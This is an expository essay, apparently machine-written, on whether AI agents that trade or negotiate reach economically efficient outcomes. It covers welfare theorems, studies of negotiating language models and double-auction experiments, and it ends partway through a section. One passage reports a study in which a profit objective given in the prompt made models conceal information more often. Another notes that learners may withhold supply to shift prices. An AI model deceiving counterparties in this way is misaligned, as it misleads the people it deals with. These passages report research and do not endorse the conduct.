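# Efficiency of outcomes when AI agents with different objectives share resources

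## What it means for agents to leave gains unrealised

When two parties value things differently, some exchange between them will usually leave both better off. Economists call the value that such an exchange adds the gains from trade, and a large part of welfare economics concerns when people capture those gains and when they fail to. The same question now applies to AI agents. Shopping assistants already make purchases for their users, and marketplaces are emerging in which AI agents negotiate on both sides, as Affonso (2026) notes in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The classical theorems about efficient trade assume that agents always choose what is best for them. Trained agents are not guaranteed to do this, so how well the theorems describe them is an empirical question.

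### Surplus and efficiency

Suppose an item is worth 100 to a buyer and 60 to its seller. These valuations are the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will accept. A sale creates a surplus of 40, and the price determines only how they split it. At 70 the buyer gains 30 and the seller 10, while at 90 the buyer gains 10 and the seller 30. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) separates two cases. If the buyer's valuation is at least the seller's, any price between the two leaves neither side worse off. If it is lower, every price leaves at least one side worse off, so the rational outcome is no deal. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of efficiency, because an agent that always makes a deal will also make deals that reduce total value.

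Allocative efficiency is the realised surplus as a share of the largest attainable surplus. As the same paper points out, it is a property of the pair rather than of either agent alone. In the example above, a seller that holds out for 150 prevents the sale however well the buyer bargains.

With more than one good, the gains come from moving each good to whoever values it more. Suppose agent A values compute at 3 per unit and storage at 1, agent B values them the other way round, and each starts with two units of both. Without trade, each has a payoff of 8 (for A, two units at 3 plus two at 1). If A gives B one unit of storage for one unit of compute, both payoffs rise to 10. A second swap raises both to 12, leaving A with all the compute and B with all the storage.

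| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total | Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 8 | 8 | 16 | No |
| One unit swapped | 10 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Two units swapped | 12 | 12 | 24 | Yes |
| A holds everything | 16 | 0 | 16 | Yes |

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no feasible alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose agents start with resources worth 16 units in total and could raise that to 24 by trading. If they stop after one swap, at 20 units, they have captured 4 of the 8 units of available gain, an allocative efficiency of 50 per cent. Measured against total value, the same outcome scores 83 per cent (20 of 24). Published percentages use different denominators, which makes them hard to compare.

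The last row of the table shows that a Pareto-efficient outcome need not be fair. A holds everything and B has nothing, but the outcome is efficient because any transfer to B would leave A worse off. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, gives the example of a food distribution that leaves some people starving, which is Pareto efficient as long as someone else enjoys all the food. The criterion also doesn't rank every efficient outcome above every inefficient one. For example, B would much prefer no trade, which is inefficient, to the last row.

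Those two rows also have the same total surplus, 16, although only one is efficient. Total surplus is a reliable guide to Pareto efficiency only when the agents can transfer value to each other. If both valued a currency equally and B had some to spend, then starting from the last row, A could sell B its four units of storage. They are worth 4 to A and 12 to B, so any payment between those figures would leave both better off. When the agents can pay each other in this way, only the allocation with the highest total is efficient. Otherwise the total depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying all of A's valuations by ten would not change A's choices, but the total would then be largest when A holds everything.

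*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated commercial negotiations in which value is transferable. Every utility is in money, and the price is subtracted from the buyer's utility and added to the seller's, so it divides the joint surplus without changing the total. Terms such as delivery speed or the length of a lease can create surplus, because a concession that costs one side little may be worth a lot to the other. The agents, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, seldom ran out of time (0.6 to 8.2 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model), but their agreements left about 33 to 43 per cent of the maximum joint surplus unclaimed. Of Claude's agreements, 21.2 per cent were close to the efficient frontier, but only 8.5 per cent were both close to it and reasonably balanced in how they divided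 the surplus.

No single figure describes how much language models waste in negotiation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a far smaller shortfall than AgenticPay, only 4.56 percentage points in simulated supply-chain bargaining. Failed negotiations account for 1.11 points, economically irrational agreements for 0.56, and deals on mediocre terms for 2.89. The flagship models lost just 1.11 points, all from mediocre terms. Part of the difference between the studies probably comes from the tasks, since AgenticPay's agents had to read product images, guess at hidden preferences over several terms and, in most tasks, deal with more than one possible partner or product.

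### Utility maximisers and trained agents

In theory, a utility maximiser is an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out the standard axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s for choices between gambles. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness), and its preferences contain no cycles (transitivity). For any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is equally good (continuity). Mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which of the two the agent prefers (independence). An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they can be represented by giving each outcome a numerical utility, with the agent always choosing the gamble with the highest average utility. The axioms do not require selfishness, so an agent that cares about its trading partner can satisfy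 all of them.

We can test whether an agent chooses consistently without looking inside it. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases is consistent with maximising some well-behaved utility function if and only if it satisfies a condition now called GARP, which in essence forbids circular choices. An agent that passes this test may still be pursuing something other than what its designer wanted.

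Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, so that actions which earned more reward in training become more likely. Unlike the theoretical agent, the trained agent may not maximise its reward. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure the shortfall as the true value of the best action minus the true value of the action taken. In the compute-and-storage example, if B would accept a second swap but A's policy stops after the first, A's shortfall is 2.

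Qian and colleagues then split the difference in this loss between training and deployment into two components. One comes from changes in the environment, and they prove an upper limit on it that grows with the statistical distance between the training and deployment conditions. The other comes from the difficulty of generalising from a finite number of training episodes. In small simulated navigation tasks, more varied training environments reduced the loss and environment shifts increased it, in line with the theory. For a trading agent, an unfamiliar partner is presumably an environment shift. However, the measure applies to one agent at a time, and a pair can leave gains unrealised even when each member's loss is zero.

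A language model learns mostly from text and from feedback on its answers, and in a negotiation it gets its objective from a sentence in the prompt. The first doubt is whether its preferences are consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) infers preferences from the scores that models assign to the options on a menu. The models' choices were coherent about economic content but also shifted with features of the menu that had no economic meaning.

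Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate what a model values from how well it acts on those values. They prompted three open-weight language models with 24 preference profiles, had them play three games about shared resources, and fitted two sets of parameters to their choices. The first set describes how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The second describes imperfections in its decisions: short-sighted planning, noisy selection, a habit of repeating the last move, and random lapses. A behavioural model with both sets of parameters predicted new choices better than one that assumed the language models pursued their prompted preferences optimally.

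The profiles generally followed broad instructions. Those told to care only about themselves had an average estimated weight of 0.05 on the partner's payoff, and those told to care only about the partner had 0.93. Finer distinctions were lost, with intended weights of one third and one half on material payoffs producing nearly identical estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. The weights also depended on the game. A purely environmental profile put a weight of 0.99 on the environment in a game about averting a collective loss, but only 0.42 in one about harvesting a common stock. Abels and colleagues tested a single wording of each profile with scripted partners, and they concede that their method cannot uniquely separate preference from error. Still, telling an agent to value two things equally seems to constrain its behaviour only loosely.

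An objective given in a prompt can change behaviour in a direction that the objective does not explain. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), an agent was told to maximise quarterly returns and had an opportunity to conceal information. Concealment preserved its gains in some versions of the task and forfeited them in others. A true maximiser would conceal more in the first case and less in the second. With a Gemma model, the instruction made concealment 12 percentage points more common in the versions where hiding information paid off, but also 3 points more common in those where it cost the agent its gains. The corresponding increases for a Qwen model were 9 and 4 points. The comparison was exploratory, and the checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard, so confusion about the payoffs may explain some of this result.

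### The rational benchmark

Agents can leave gains unrealised even without these imperfections, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Two suspects in separate cells must each decide whether to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

Trade itself can have this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two people who each prefer the other's cap to their own and must decide separately whether to hand theirs over. The compute-and-storage swap works the same way if nobody enforces it. Each agent chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to send its two less-valued units or keep them. If both send, both get 12. If both keep, both stay at 8. If A keeps its storage while B sends compute, A has 14 and B has 6. Whatever B does, A gains 2 by keeping,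 and the same is true for B. Two perfect optimisers therefore finish at 8 each, which is the only one of the four possible outcomes that is not Pareto efficient.

Inefficiency alone, then, does not show irrationality. To judge a learned agent one needs a rational benchmark: the outcome that theory predicts for utility maximisers in the same setting with the same information. The shortfall from the maximum then has two parts. The benchmark's own distance from the maximum is a loss due to incentives or hidden information, which better optimisation by the same agents would not remove. The distance from the benchmark to the realised outcome is the loss that learning added. Suppose two trained agents end at 10 and 10. If they could make binding swaps and knew each other's valuations, informed optimisers would have had every reason to make the second swap, and learning cost them 4 units of surplus.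 If nothing bound them, the benchmark is no trade at all and they beat it by 4. (Where theory permits several equilibria, the benchmark is a range.)

Language models sometimes cooperate more than theory predicts for rational players. Affonso tested 25 models on the same games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. A rational player has no reason to cooperate in a known last round, since nobody can retaliate, and by the same logic none in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In the final round, where theory predicts no cooperation and people cooperate about 10 to 20 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round nine and then never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano came closest to the rational player, and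 two copies of such a player would forgo nearly all the available gains.

Whether the cooperators were making a mistake depends on what they value. In the unenforced swap, A loses 2 and B gains 6 when A sends two units, so sending is optimal for A if it gives B's payoff more than a third of the weight it gives its own. Affonso suggests that the models may have kept cooperating late in the game because they valued cooperation itself, but cannot rule out that they failed to reason backwards from the end. A benchmark's designers have to fix the objective in advance, and they usually choose the payoff assigned to the agent or the payoff of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

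Hidden preferences make it harder to tell whether a negotiation has left gains unrealised, but they don't necessarily prevent agents from finding those gains. In *Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation*, Murthy, Karabag and Topcu (2024) present a trading algorithm that uses only the other side's acceptance or rejection of each offer. Every rejection narrows down which trades the other side might want. They prove that, for suitably smooth and concave utilities, after finitely many rejections the algorithm either finds a trade that benefits both sides or has reached a point where no trade could improve both by more than a small margin. The proof assumes that the other side accepts any trade that benefits it. Real bargainers may hold out for more, and this strategic use of private information can prevent even rational agents from reaching a deal.

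*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on which kind of loss dominates between language models. The agents negotiated over five issues with five settings each, few enough to list all 3,125 possible packages. Of 160 negotiations, 96.2 per cent ended in agreement, but only 0.7 per cent of the deals were Pareto efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5 per cent of the available joint value. A package drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would have lost 24.1 per cent. Both sides wanted the same setting on one issue, but 76.6 per cent of deals missed it. Agents told to describe their priorities truthfully lost 19.5 per cent and agents permitted to mislead lost 21.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error, so strategic concealment explains little of the loss. The study has no estimate of what rational negotiators with the same information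 would have achieved, so the split between the two kinds of loss remains uncertain, but most of the loss looks like the learned kind.

They also found a likely mechanism, which is that a model tends to assume its negotiating partner shares its priorities. A model read finished transcripts and guessed the partner's top priority, while the experimenters varied only the model's own payoff table. It was right 66.6 per cent of the time when its table matched the partner's and 51.6 per cent when the tables were opposed. All the guesses came from one model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. If agent A had the same tendency, it would assume that B values compute as much as it does, and might never ask for the second unit.

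## The first welfare theorem and what it requires of the agents

The first welfare theorem is the result that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, every good has a price, each agent picks the best bundle of goods it can afford at those prices, and supply equals demand. The agents don't need to know each other's preferences, because each responds only to the prices.

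The compute-and-storage example has such an equilibrium. If both goods cost 1 per unit, each agent's initial four units give it a budget of 4. A, which values compute at 3 and storage at 1, spends its whole budget on four units of compute. B, which has the opposite valuations, buys four units of storage. There are four units of each good, so supply equals demand. Each agent ends up with goods it values at 12, the same outcome as after two swaps.

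### The proof

No other allocation can make both agents better off. A gets at most 3 units of value per unit of money, so any bundle worth more than 12 to A costs more than 4. The same is true for B. An allocation that both prefer would therefore cost more than 8, but all the compute and storage together cost exactly 8.

The general proof has the same steps. Let p be the prices and ωᵢ agent i's initial resources, so that its budget is p·ωᵢ. Suppose that every agent strictly prefers its bundle xᵢ in some other allocation to the one it chose. Agent i could not afford xᵢ, or it would have chosen it, so p·xᵢ > p·ωᵢ. Summing over all agents gives p·Σxᵢ > p·Σωᵢ. But a feasible allocation only redistributes the resources that exist, so Σxᵢ = Σωᵢ and the two sides must be equal. This contradiction shows that no such allocation is feasible. If firms also produce goods, the proof must also assume that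 they maximise profit, so that no feasible production plan is worth more at the equilibrium prices than the one they chose.

This argument shows that no alternative is strictly better for everyone, which economists call weak Pareto efficiency. It does not exclude an alternative that helps one agent and leaves the others indifferent. *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* (Hammond, 1997) illustrates the gap with a one-good economy in which one consumer already has enough of the good. Suppose A holds ten units of compute and can use only six, while B could always use more. A can afford nothing better than what it has, so keeping all ten units is an equilibrium, but giving the spare four to B would help B without hurting A.

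Local nonsatiation closes this gap. It requires that, arbitrarily close to any bundle, there is another that the agent strictly prefers. Suppose an agent likes some other bundle exactly as much as its equilibrium bundle, but that bundle costs less than its budget. Then some bundle close to the cheaper one is strictly better and still affordable. By transitivity it is also better than the equilibrium bundle, so the agent would have chosen it. An equally good bundle must therefore cost at least the whole budget, and a strictly better one must cost more. If a reallocation made one agent better off and none worse off, its total cost would again exceed the value of everything available. No such reallocation is feasible, so the equilibrium is fully Pareto efficient.

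### Which premises a learned agent meets

The theorem assumes that each agent takes prices as given, has locally nonsatiated preferences, and chooses its best affordable bundle. It also assumes that markets are complete and that there are no externalities.

An agent takes prices as given if it ignores its own influence on them. In the negotiation experiments described above, the agents bargained over the terms themselves, so the surplus they lost does not contradict the theorem. In a small market, skilled optimisation can make the outcome worse. Suppose that A offers storage, B offers compute, and the price adjusts so that all the storage offered trades for all the compute offered. If both offer two units, each gets a payoff of 12. If A offers only one unit while B still offers two, A gets both units of compute, keeps a unit of storage and ends up with 13. B has the same incentive to hold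 back a unit, but if both do so, they trade one unit for one and each gets 10. A reinforcement learner whose reward is its final payoff may well discover this tactic, since training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including shifting the price in its favour. Among thousands of traders, no single agent moves the price much, so the assumption that agents take prices as given is approximately true for both learners and perfect optimisers.

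Markets are complete when everything the agents care about has a price. Hammond treats the same item as a different good if it is delivered at another time, in another place or under other circumstances. By that standard, an agent faces a missing market if it can buy compute today but cannot reserve it for next week on condition that its current job succeeds. Externalities are also effects without a price. *When Do Markets Work?* (Li, Zenou and Zhou, 2026) finds that with externalities between neighbours in a network, equilibrium is efficient only under a special symmetry condition. Training the agents has little bearing on whether markets are complete or externalities are absent. Even perfect optimisers can lose surplus when markets are missing or effects have no price, and the rational benchmark includes that loss.

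Whether an agent is nonsatiated depends on how its designer writes the objective. A shopping agent told only to buy a laptop with certain features fully meets its objective by buying any such laptop, so it may pay 900 when 700 would do. If the objective also places value on leftover money, the theorem's premise holds again, because a little more money is always better.

Early evidence suggested that language models choose the best affordable bundle. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to allocate in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. They scored its consistency with an index that equals 1 when some utility function fits every choice and falls as the inconsistencies become more costly. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people in comparable experiments. But each task had only two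 goods and few budgets, which limited the opportunities for inconsistency. Developers routinely give agents a role, and a later study by Wen found that assigning one, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced a model's consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also finds that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports on twelve models that chose between investments with stated returns and risks. The models ranked the investments almost perfectly transitively and rejected options that were worse in every respect. However, moving an option to another place in the menu, or adding a plainly inferior third option, changed how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The ranking stayed relatively stable, so these changes affected choices mainly when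 a model was already close to indifferent.

Theorists sometimes take this premise for granted when they model AI systems. In *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems*, Garnier (2026) treats each language-model agent as a profit-maximising firm and derives both welfare theorems for such agents under a central orchestrator. The paper leaves agents that learn or act strategically as open problems.

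### How little rationality the proof needs

The weak version of the theorem requires of each agent only that anything it strictly prefers to its chosen bundle costs more than its budget. Hammond's proof of this version places no further restriction on preferences, so they need not be complete, transitive or representable by a utility function.

Incomplete preferences are common among people. *On the Role of Complete, Transitive Preferences in Equilibrium Theory* (Gale and Mas-Colell, 1977) gives the example of someone who puts off deciding between a picnic next Sunday and a televised football game because they have no clear preference. Such an agent may pick either option without affecting the proof.

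An agent with intransitive preferences violates the condition only in some cases. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If it can afford all three, it violates the condition whatever it picks, because it prefers another bundle within its budget. If Z is too expensive, it can satisfy the condition by picking X, because Z is the only bundle it prefers to X.

An economy can have an equilibrium even when its agents' preferences are incomplete or intransitive. Balasko and Tvede (2009), in *General equilibrium without utility functions*, recount how economists proved this. David Schmeidler first proved existence without completeness, but only for economies with a continuum of consumers. Mas-Colell (1974), in *An equilibrium existence theorem without complete or transitive preferences*, then dropped both completeness and transitivity. HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences*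 describes this as the breakthrough, partly because it did not need an infinite number of agents. Gale and Mas-Colell (1975), in *An equilibrium existence theorem for a general model without ordered preferences*, gave one of several alternative proofs. These results still assume that preferences are continuous and, in a suitable sense, convex.

Fon and Otani (1979), in *Classical welfare theorems with non-transitive and non-complete preferences*, extended the welfare theorems to economies whose agents have such preferences. Full Pareto efficiency is harder to prove without transitivity, which the usual proof needs to derive it from local nonsatiation. In *Remarks on the first welfare theorem with nonordered preferences*, Weymark (1985) gives a counterexample showing that, without transitivity, nonsatiation and ordinary convexity do not guarantee full efficiency. Replacing ordinary convexity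 with a stronger form does guarantee it.

The same reasoning applies to an agent whose choices depend on the order of a menu. One bundle counts as better than another only if the agent would choose it over the other whatever the order of the menu. The agent could not have afforded any bundle that is better in this sense than the one it chose, so weak efficiency follows as before.

However, the less an agent's choices reveal a definite preference, the less the theorem establishes. It can hold for very irrational agents but establish almost nothing. For example, an agent that chooses at random and never strictly prefers anything satisfies the condition trivially. Its presence also makes every allocation in the economy weakly efficient, because there is no alternative that everyone strictly prefers.

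Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, offer a way to judge efficiency when nobody knows the agents' utility functions, as is the case with most language models. They test whether an allocation is efficient for some set of utilities consistent with the agents' past choices. This is true exactly when the allocation is efficient for a partial ranking built from those choices and an assumption of convexity. The method also gives bounds on how inefficient an allocation is. However, because an allocation passes if even one consistent set of utilities makes it efficient, a short record of choices will rule out very little.

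### When agents are only nearly optimal

For learned agents, it is more useful to allow mistakes and limit the total payoff lost to them. This is possible when utilities are linear in money and the agents have enough money to buy what they want. Agent i's payoff from a bundle xᵢ is then its valuation of the bundle minus the price, vᵢ(xᵢ) − p·xᵢ. Let the agent's error eᵢ be the best payoff available to it at prices p minus the payoff from the bundle it chose.

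Now compare the realised allocation with the one that maximises total surplus, in which agent i gets x*ᵢ. The agent could have bought x*ᵢ, so its actual payoff falls short of what x*ᵢ would have given it by at most eᵢ:

vᵢ(xᵢ) − p·xᵢ ≥ vᵢ(x*ᵢ) − p·x*ᵢ − eᵢ

Add this up over all agents, including sellers. If markets clear, both allocations distribute the same total supply, so the price terms cancel:

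Σvᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ Σvᵢ(x*ᵢ) − Σeᵢ

Total surplus therefore falls short of the maximum by at most the sum of the errors. When every error eᵢ is zero, this is the first welfare theorem for utilities linear in money.

Suppose a provider sells two compute slots that it has no other use for. Three buyers want one slot each and value it at 100, 80 and 60. At a price of 70, the first two should buy, for a total surplus of 180. If the second buyer's agent stays out and the third buyer's agent buys instead, the total surplus falls to 160.

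| Buyer | True valuation | Best choice at 70 | Actual choice | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | Buy, gaining 30 | Buys, gaining 30 | 0 |
| Second | 80 | Buy, gaining 10 | Stays out, gaining 0 | 10 |
| Third | 60 | Stay out, gaining 0 | Buys, losing 10 | 10 |

The surplus is now 160, and the loss of 20 equals the sum of the errors. At other prices the bound can be loose. At a price of 90, for example, the second buyer is right to stay out and the third buyer's error is 30, but the loss is still 20.

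The bound depends on the market clearing. If the second buyer stays out and nobody takes its place, one slot remains unsold at a price of 70. Surplus falls by 80 to 100, although only one agent erred, and only by 10. A market of nearly optimal agents can therefore be very inefficient if the price fails to match supply with demand.

The errors are measured against true valuations, so they may not show up in the agents' own estimates. If the third buyer's agent wrongly believes the slot is worth 85 to its principal, buying at 70 looks like a gain of 15. If the second buyer's agent believes it is worth 65, staying out looks right. Both agents choose optimally given their estimates, so a consistency test would detect no error, but the market still loses 20. If an agent's estimate of each bundle is off by at most d, its error is at most 2d, since it may overrate what it buys by d and underrate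 the best alternative by d. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, derives a bound of this form for AI delegates.

Attitudes to risk can produce the same kind of error. All twelve models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* were risk averse, to a degree that varied between developers. A risk-averse model may quite consistently turn down gambles that a risk-neutral principal would want. Fine-tuning can partly correct this error, since it brought one open model's choices close to preset levels of risk tolerance. The models' sensitivity to the order of the options may do little harm, as long as it changes their choices only between options they value almost equally and their valuations match the principal's.

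Computer scientists have long used a special case of the bound. Bertsekas's *Auction Algorithms* considers how to match n people with n objects, one each, to maximise the total benefit. If every person's object is within ε of the best available to them at current prices, the total is within nε of the maximum. The proof is to raise each person's valuation of the object they received by at most ε, just enough to make it their best choice. The matching is then an exact equilibrium of the adjusted problem, and the adjustments change the total by no more than nε. If all the benefits are whole numbers and nε is less than 1 (for example, ten people and an ε of 0.09), the matching must be optimal, because any suboptimal matching would fall short by at least 1.

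### The second welfare theorem

An equilibrium can be efficient and still very unequal, because trade starts from whatever the agents own. The second welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, any Pareto-efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium after a suitable redistribution of wealth.

Suppose someone wants A to end up with all four units of compute and one of storage, for a payoff of 13, and B with the other three units of storage, for a payoff of 9. This allocation is efficient because B has only storage and so has nothing to offer A for its unit of storage. Prices of 3 per unit of compute and 1 per unit of storage support it. At those prices, each agent's initial resources are worth 8, while A's target bundle costs 13 and B's costs 3, so B must first transfer 5 to A. Without the transfer, the market would give each agent a payoff of 12.

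The transfer has to be a lump sum, meaning it cannot depend on what the agents do. Otherwise they would change their behaviour to receive more or pay less. An organisation that runs all the agents can set their starting budgets. If the agents belong to independent companies, there may be nobody with the authority to do this, or with enough information about the agents' preferences to choose the right amounts.

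Maskin and Roberts (2007), in *On the fundamental theorems of general equilibrium*, show that the second welfare theorem follows from a revealed-preference argument as simple as the usual proof of the first. One way to make such an argument is to start the agents at the target allocation and suppose that an equilibrium exists from there. Each agent can afford to keep its bundle, so nobody ends up worse off, and because the target is efficient, nobody ends up better off. Each agent's target bundle is therefore a best choice at the equilibrium prices, so the target is itself an equilibrium.

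Convexity normally guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Preferences are convex if a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Agents that need several resources together can have preferences that are not convex. Suppose a provider has two machines. Agent A needs both for a job worth 100 and gets nothing from one, while agent B needs only one, for a job worth 60. The efficient allocation gives both machines to A. To keep B from buying, each machine must cost at least 60, but then the pair costs at least 120 and A will not buy it, so no price per machine supports the efficient allocation. Setting a separate price for every bundle and every buyer solves the problem here, and *Learning Competitive Equilibria in Noisy Combinatorial Markets* (2021) uses prices of this kind.

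Production can raise a similar difficulty. In an example of Hammond's, a firm must use a minimum amount of an input before it can produce anything. At the prices that match its efficient plan, the firm would make a loss, so it would do better to shut down. The first theorem needs no convexity, because it assumes that the agents are already in equilibrium.

### Reaching equilibrium

Neither theorem implies that agents will reach an equilibrium. Hammond notes that an economy may have several equilibria, some much less desirable than others, and that the desirable one may be less stable. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a related difficulty with Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In general two-player games, no procedure can guarantee that players who adjust their strategies without knowing each other's payoffs will get close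 to a Nash equilibrium quickly. This result does not carry over directly to competitive markets, which have more structure than arbitrary games.

Economists have often modelled the search for equilibrium as tâtonnement, a process in which prices rise for goods in excess demand and fall for goods in excess supply. Balasko and Tvede show that, under certain smoothness and convexity conditions, equilibrium is unique and stable under this process when equilibrium involves only small trades. Their result requires every agent to have well-behaved demand, but not complete or transitive preferences.

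Whether Bertsekas's auction ends can depend on a small detail of the bidding rule. In the simplest version, a bidder who would prefer another object takes it and raises its price until it is as attractive as their second choice. When several bidders compete for a few equally attractive objects, the raise is zero and they can keep taking the objects from each other forever. Adding a minimum raise of ε guarantees that the auction ends, with everyone within ε of their best choice. For many problems, the number of rounds is roughly proportional to the largest valuation divided by ε, so halving ε roughly doubles the number of rounds. The guarantee holds only for bidders that follow this rule exactly. A trained agent follows whatever bidding rule it learned, which may leave the market far from any price at which supply equals demand.

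## Whether language-model traders reach the efficient market outcome

A market in competitive equilibrium is efficient by the first welfare theorem, but the theorem does not explain how traders who know only their own valuations find the equilibrium price. In laboratory markets, people usually find it within a few rounds of trading. Language models in the same kind of market have done much worse, although the result depends heavily on the model and the auction rules.

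### The continuous double auction

Most of these experiments use the continuous double auction, the format of most large stock and commodity exchanges. Buyers can post bids (the prices they offer to pay) and sellers can post asks (the prices they offer to accept) at any time, and everyone sees every offer. The highest open bid and lowest open ask are the standing quotes, and the gap between them is the spread.

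Suppose a buyer bids $1.00 and a seller asks $3.60, a spread of $2.60. Another buyer then raises the bid to $1.40, and another seller cuts the ask to $2.20. Any buyer can now accept the $2.20 ask by bidding at least that much, which traders call crossing the spread. A buyer who does so trades with that seller at $2.20, and both drop out for the rest of the round while the others continue. The price comes from the traders' own bids and asks, without anyone collecting valuations or calculating it.

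Smith (1962) tested whether this process leads to equilibrium in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*. In the first experiment, each of 11 buyers received a card showing the most they could pay for one unit, and each of 11 sellers received a card showing the least they could accept. The cards on each side ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Each person saw only their own card, which stayed the same for five rounds, and could trade once per round.

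At a price of $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, so supply equals demand. The six buyers' valuations add up to $15.75 and the six sellers' costs to $8.25, which makes the largest possible surplus $7.50 a round. (The buyer and seller whose cards read exactly $2.00 add nothing, so five trades among the others are enough.)

The cards alone do not guarantee this outcome. As Smith points out, all 11 buyers could trade if each were matched with a seller whose cost equalled the buyer's valuation. Nobody would make a loss, but the total surplus would be zero. To realise the full $7.50, the five buyers with the lowest valuations and the five sellers with the highest costs, called extramarginal traders, must not trade. If every price lies between $1.75 and $2.25, none of them can gain by trading. The price of a single trade only divides its surplus between the buyer and the seller,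 but widely scattered prices can reduce efficiency by letting extramarginal traders trade.

Smith measured the scatter as the standard deviation of prices around the equilibrium price, as a percentage of that price. It fell from 11.8% (about 24 cents) in the first round to 3.5% (7 cents) in the fifth, and the average price rose from $1.80 to $2.03. In the fifth round there were six trades, none involving an extramarginal trader, so the group realised the full $7.50 of possible gains. In the fourth, one extramarginal buyer and one extramarginal seller also traded, which reduced the total gains by at least 50 cents.

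Prices moved strongly towards equilibrium in eight of Smith's ten experiments. In one exception, only sellers could quote prices. In the other, every seller had the same cost and prices stayed above equilibrium. Smith also limited his conclusion to markets with public quotes and no collusion. In an earlier experiment by Edward Chamberlin, people haggled privately in pairs. Prices were volatile and the traders realised only part of the surplus, according to Gjerstad and Shachat in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*.

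### How much the auction does by itself

The contrast with Chamberlin suggests that market rules contribute a good deal to efficiency. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes a much more extreme test, which Sunder and Dhananjay Gode published in 1993. They wrote a trading program for a double auction with six buyers and six sellers, and its strategy took a single line of code. A seller asks a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random price between zero and its valuation, so neither ever proposes a trade at a loss. These "zero-intelligence" traders have no memory and do not learn or try to maximise profit.

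Gode and Sunder tested markets of zero-intelligence traders, which are programs that bid at random but are barred from trading at a loss. These markets realised about 99 per cent of the available surplus, practically the same as a market of students.

This happens because of how the auction sorts random offers. A buyer who values the good at $150 draws bids from a wider range than one who values it at $50, so more often has the highest bid. Likewise, low-cost sellers more often have the lowest ask. Trades happen between high bids and low asks, so they tend to involve the traders with the most to gain. In a simple model with one profitable pair and any number of extramarginal traders, Sunder reports that expected efficiency never falls below about 80 per cent.

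Rust, Miller and Palmer, in *Behavior of Trading Automata in a Computerized Double Auction Market*, report that more purposeful programs also did well in tournaments that began at the Santa Fe Institute in 1990. The programs used a wide variety of strategies, but prices typically converged to equilibrium and the allocations were nearly 100 per cent efficient. Sunder concludes that the market's rules contain a kind of intelligence for extracting surplus.

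Critics have questioned both parts of the 1993 result, that prices converge and that the institution deserves the credit. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images. Suppose every seller has a cost of $1 and there are more sellers than buyers. The equilibrium price is $1, but random asks are all above $1, so every trade takes place above equilibrium. The outcome can still be efficient, because it doesn't matter which seller trades. When Cliff and Bruten added simple learning to the random traders, prices were significantly closer to those of human traders.

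Gjerstad and Shachat find that random traders' prices do not settle, even in Gode and Sunder's own setting. The median standard deviation of prices within a round was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 in a model whose traders use past offers to estimate how likely a price is to be accepted, then choose the most profitable price.

Their other objection is that the ban on losing trades, which Gode and Sunder treated as a rule of the market, is better described as a minimal form of rationality in the trader. No exchange could enforce the ban, because an exchange does not know what the good is worth to each buyer. Random traders without it did not reach efficient outcomes, so the auction does most of the matching only when traders refuse to lose money. AI agents can easily meet this condition, because whoever deploys them can use ordinary software to block any order beyond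 the reservation price.

### Language models in Smith's market

Given these results, one might expect a market of language models to be close to fully efficient, since a model that can follow a rule against losing trades is at least as sophisticated as a random number generator.

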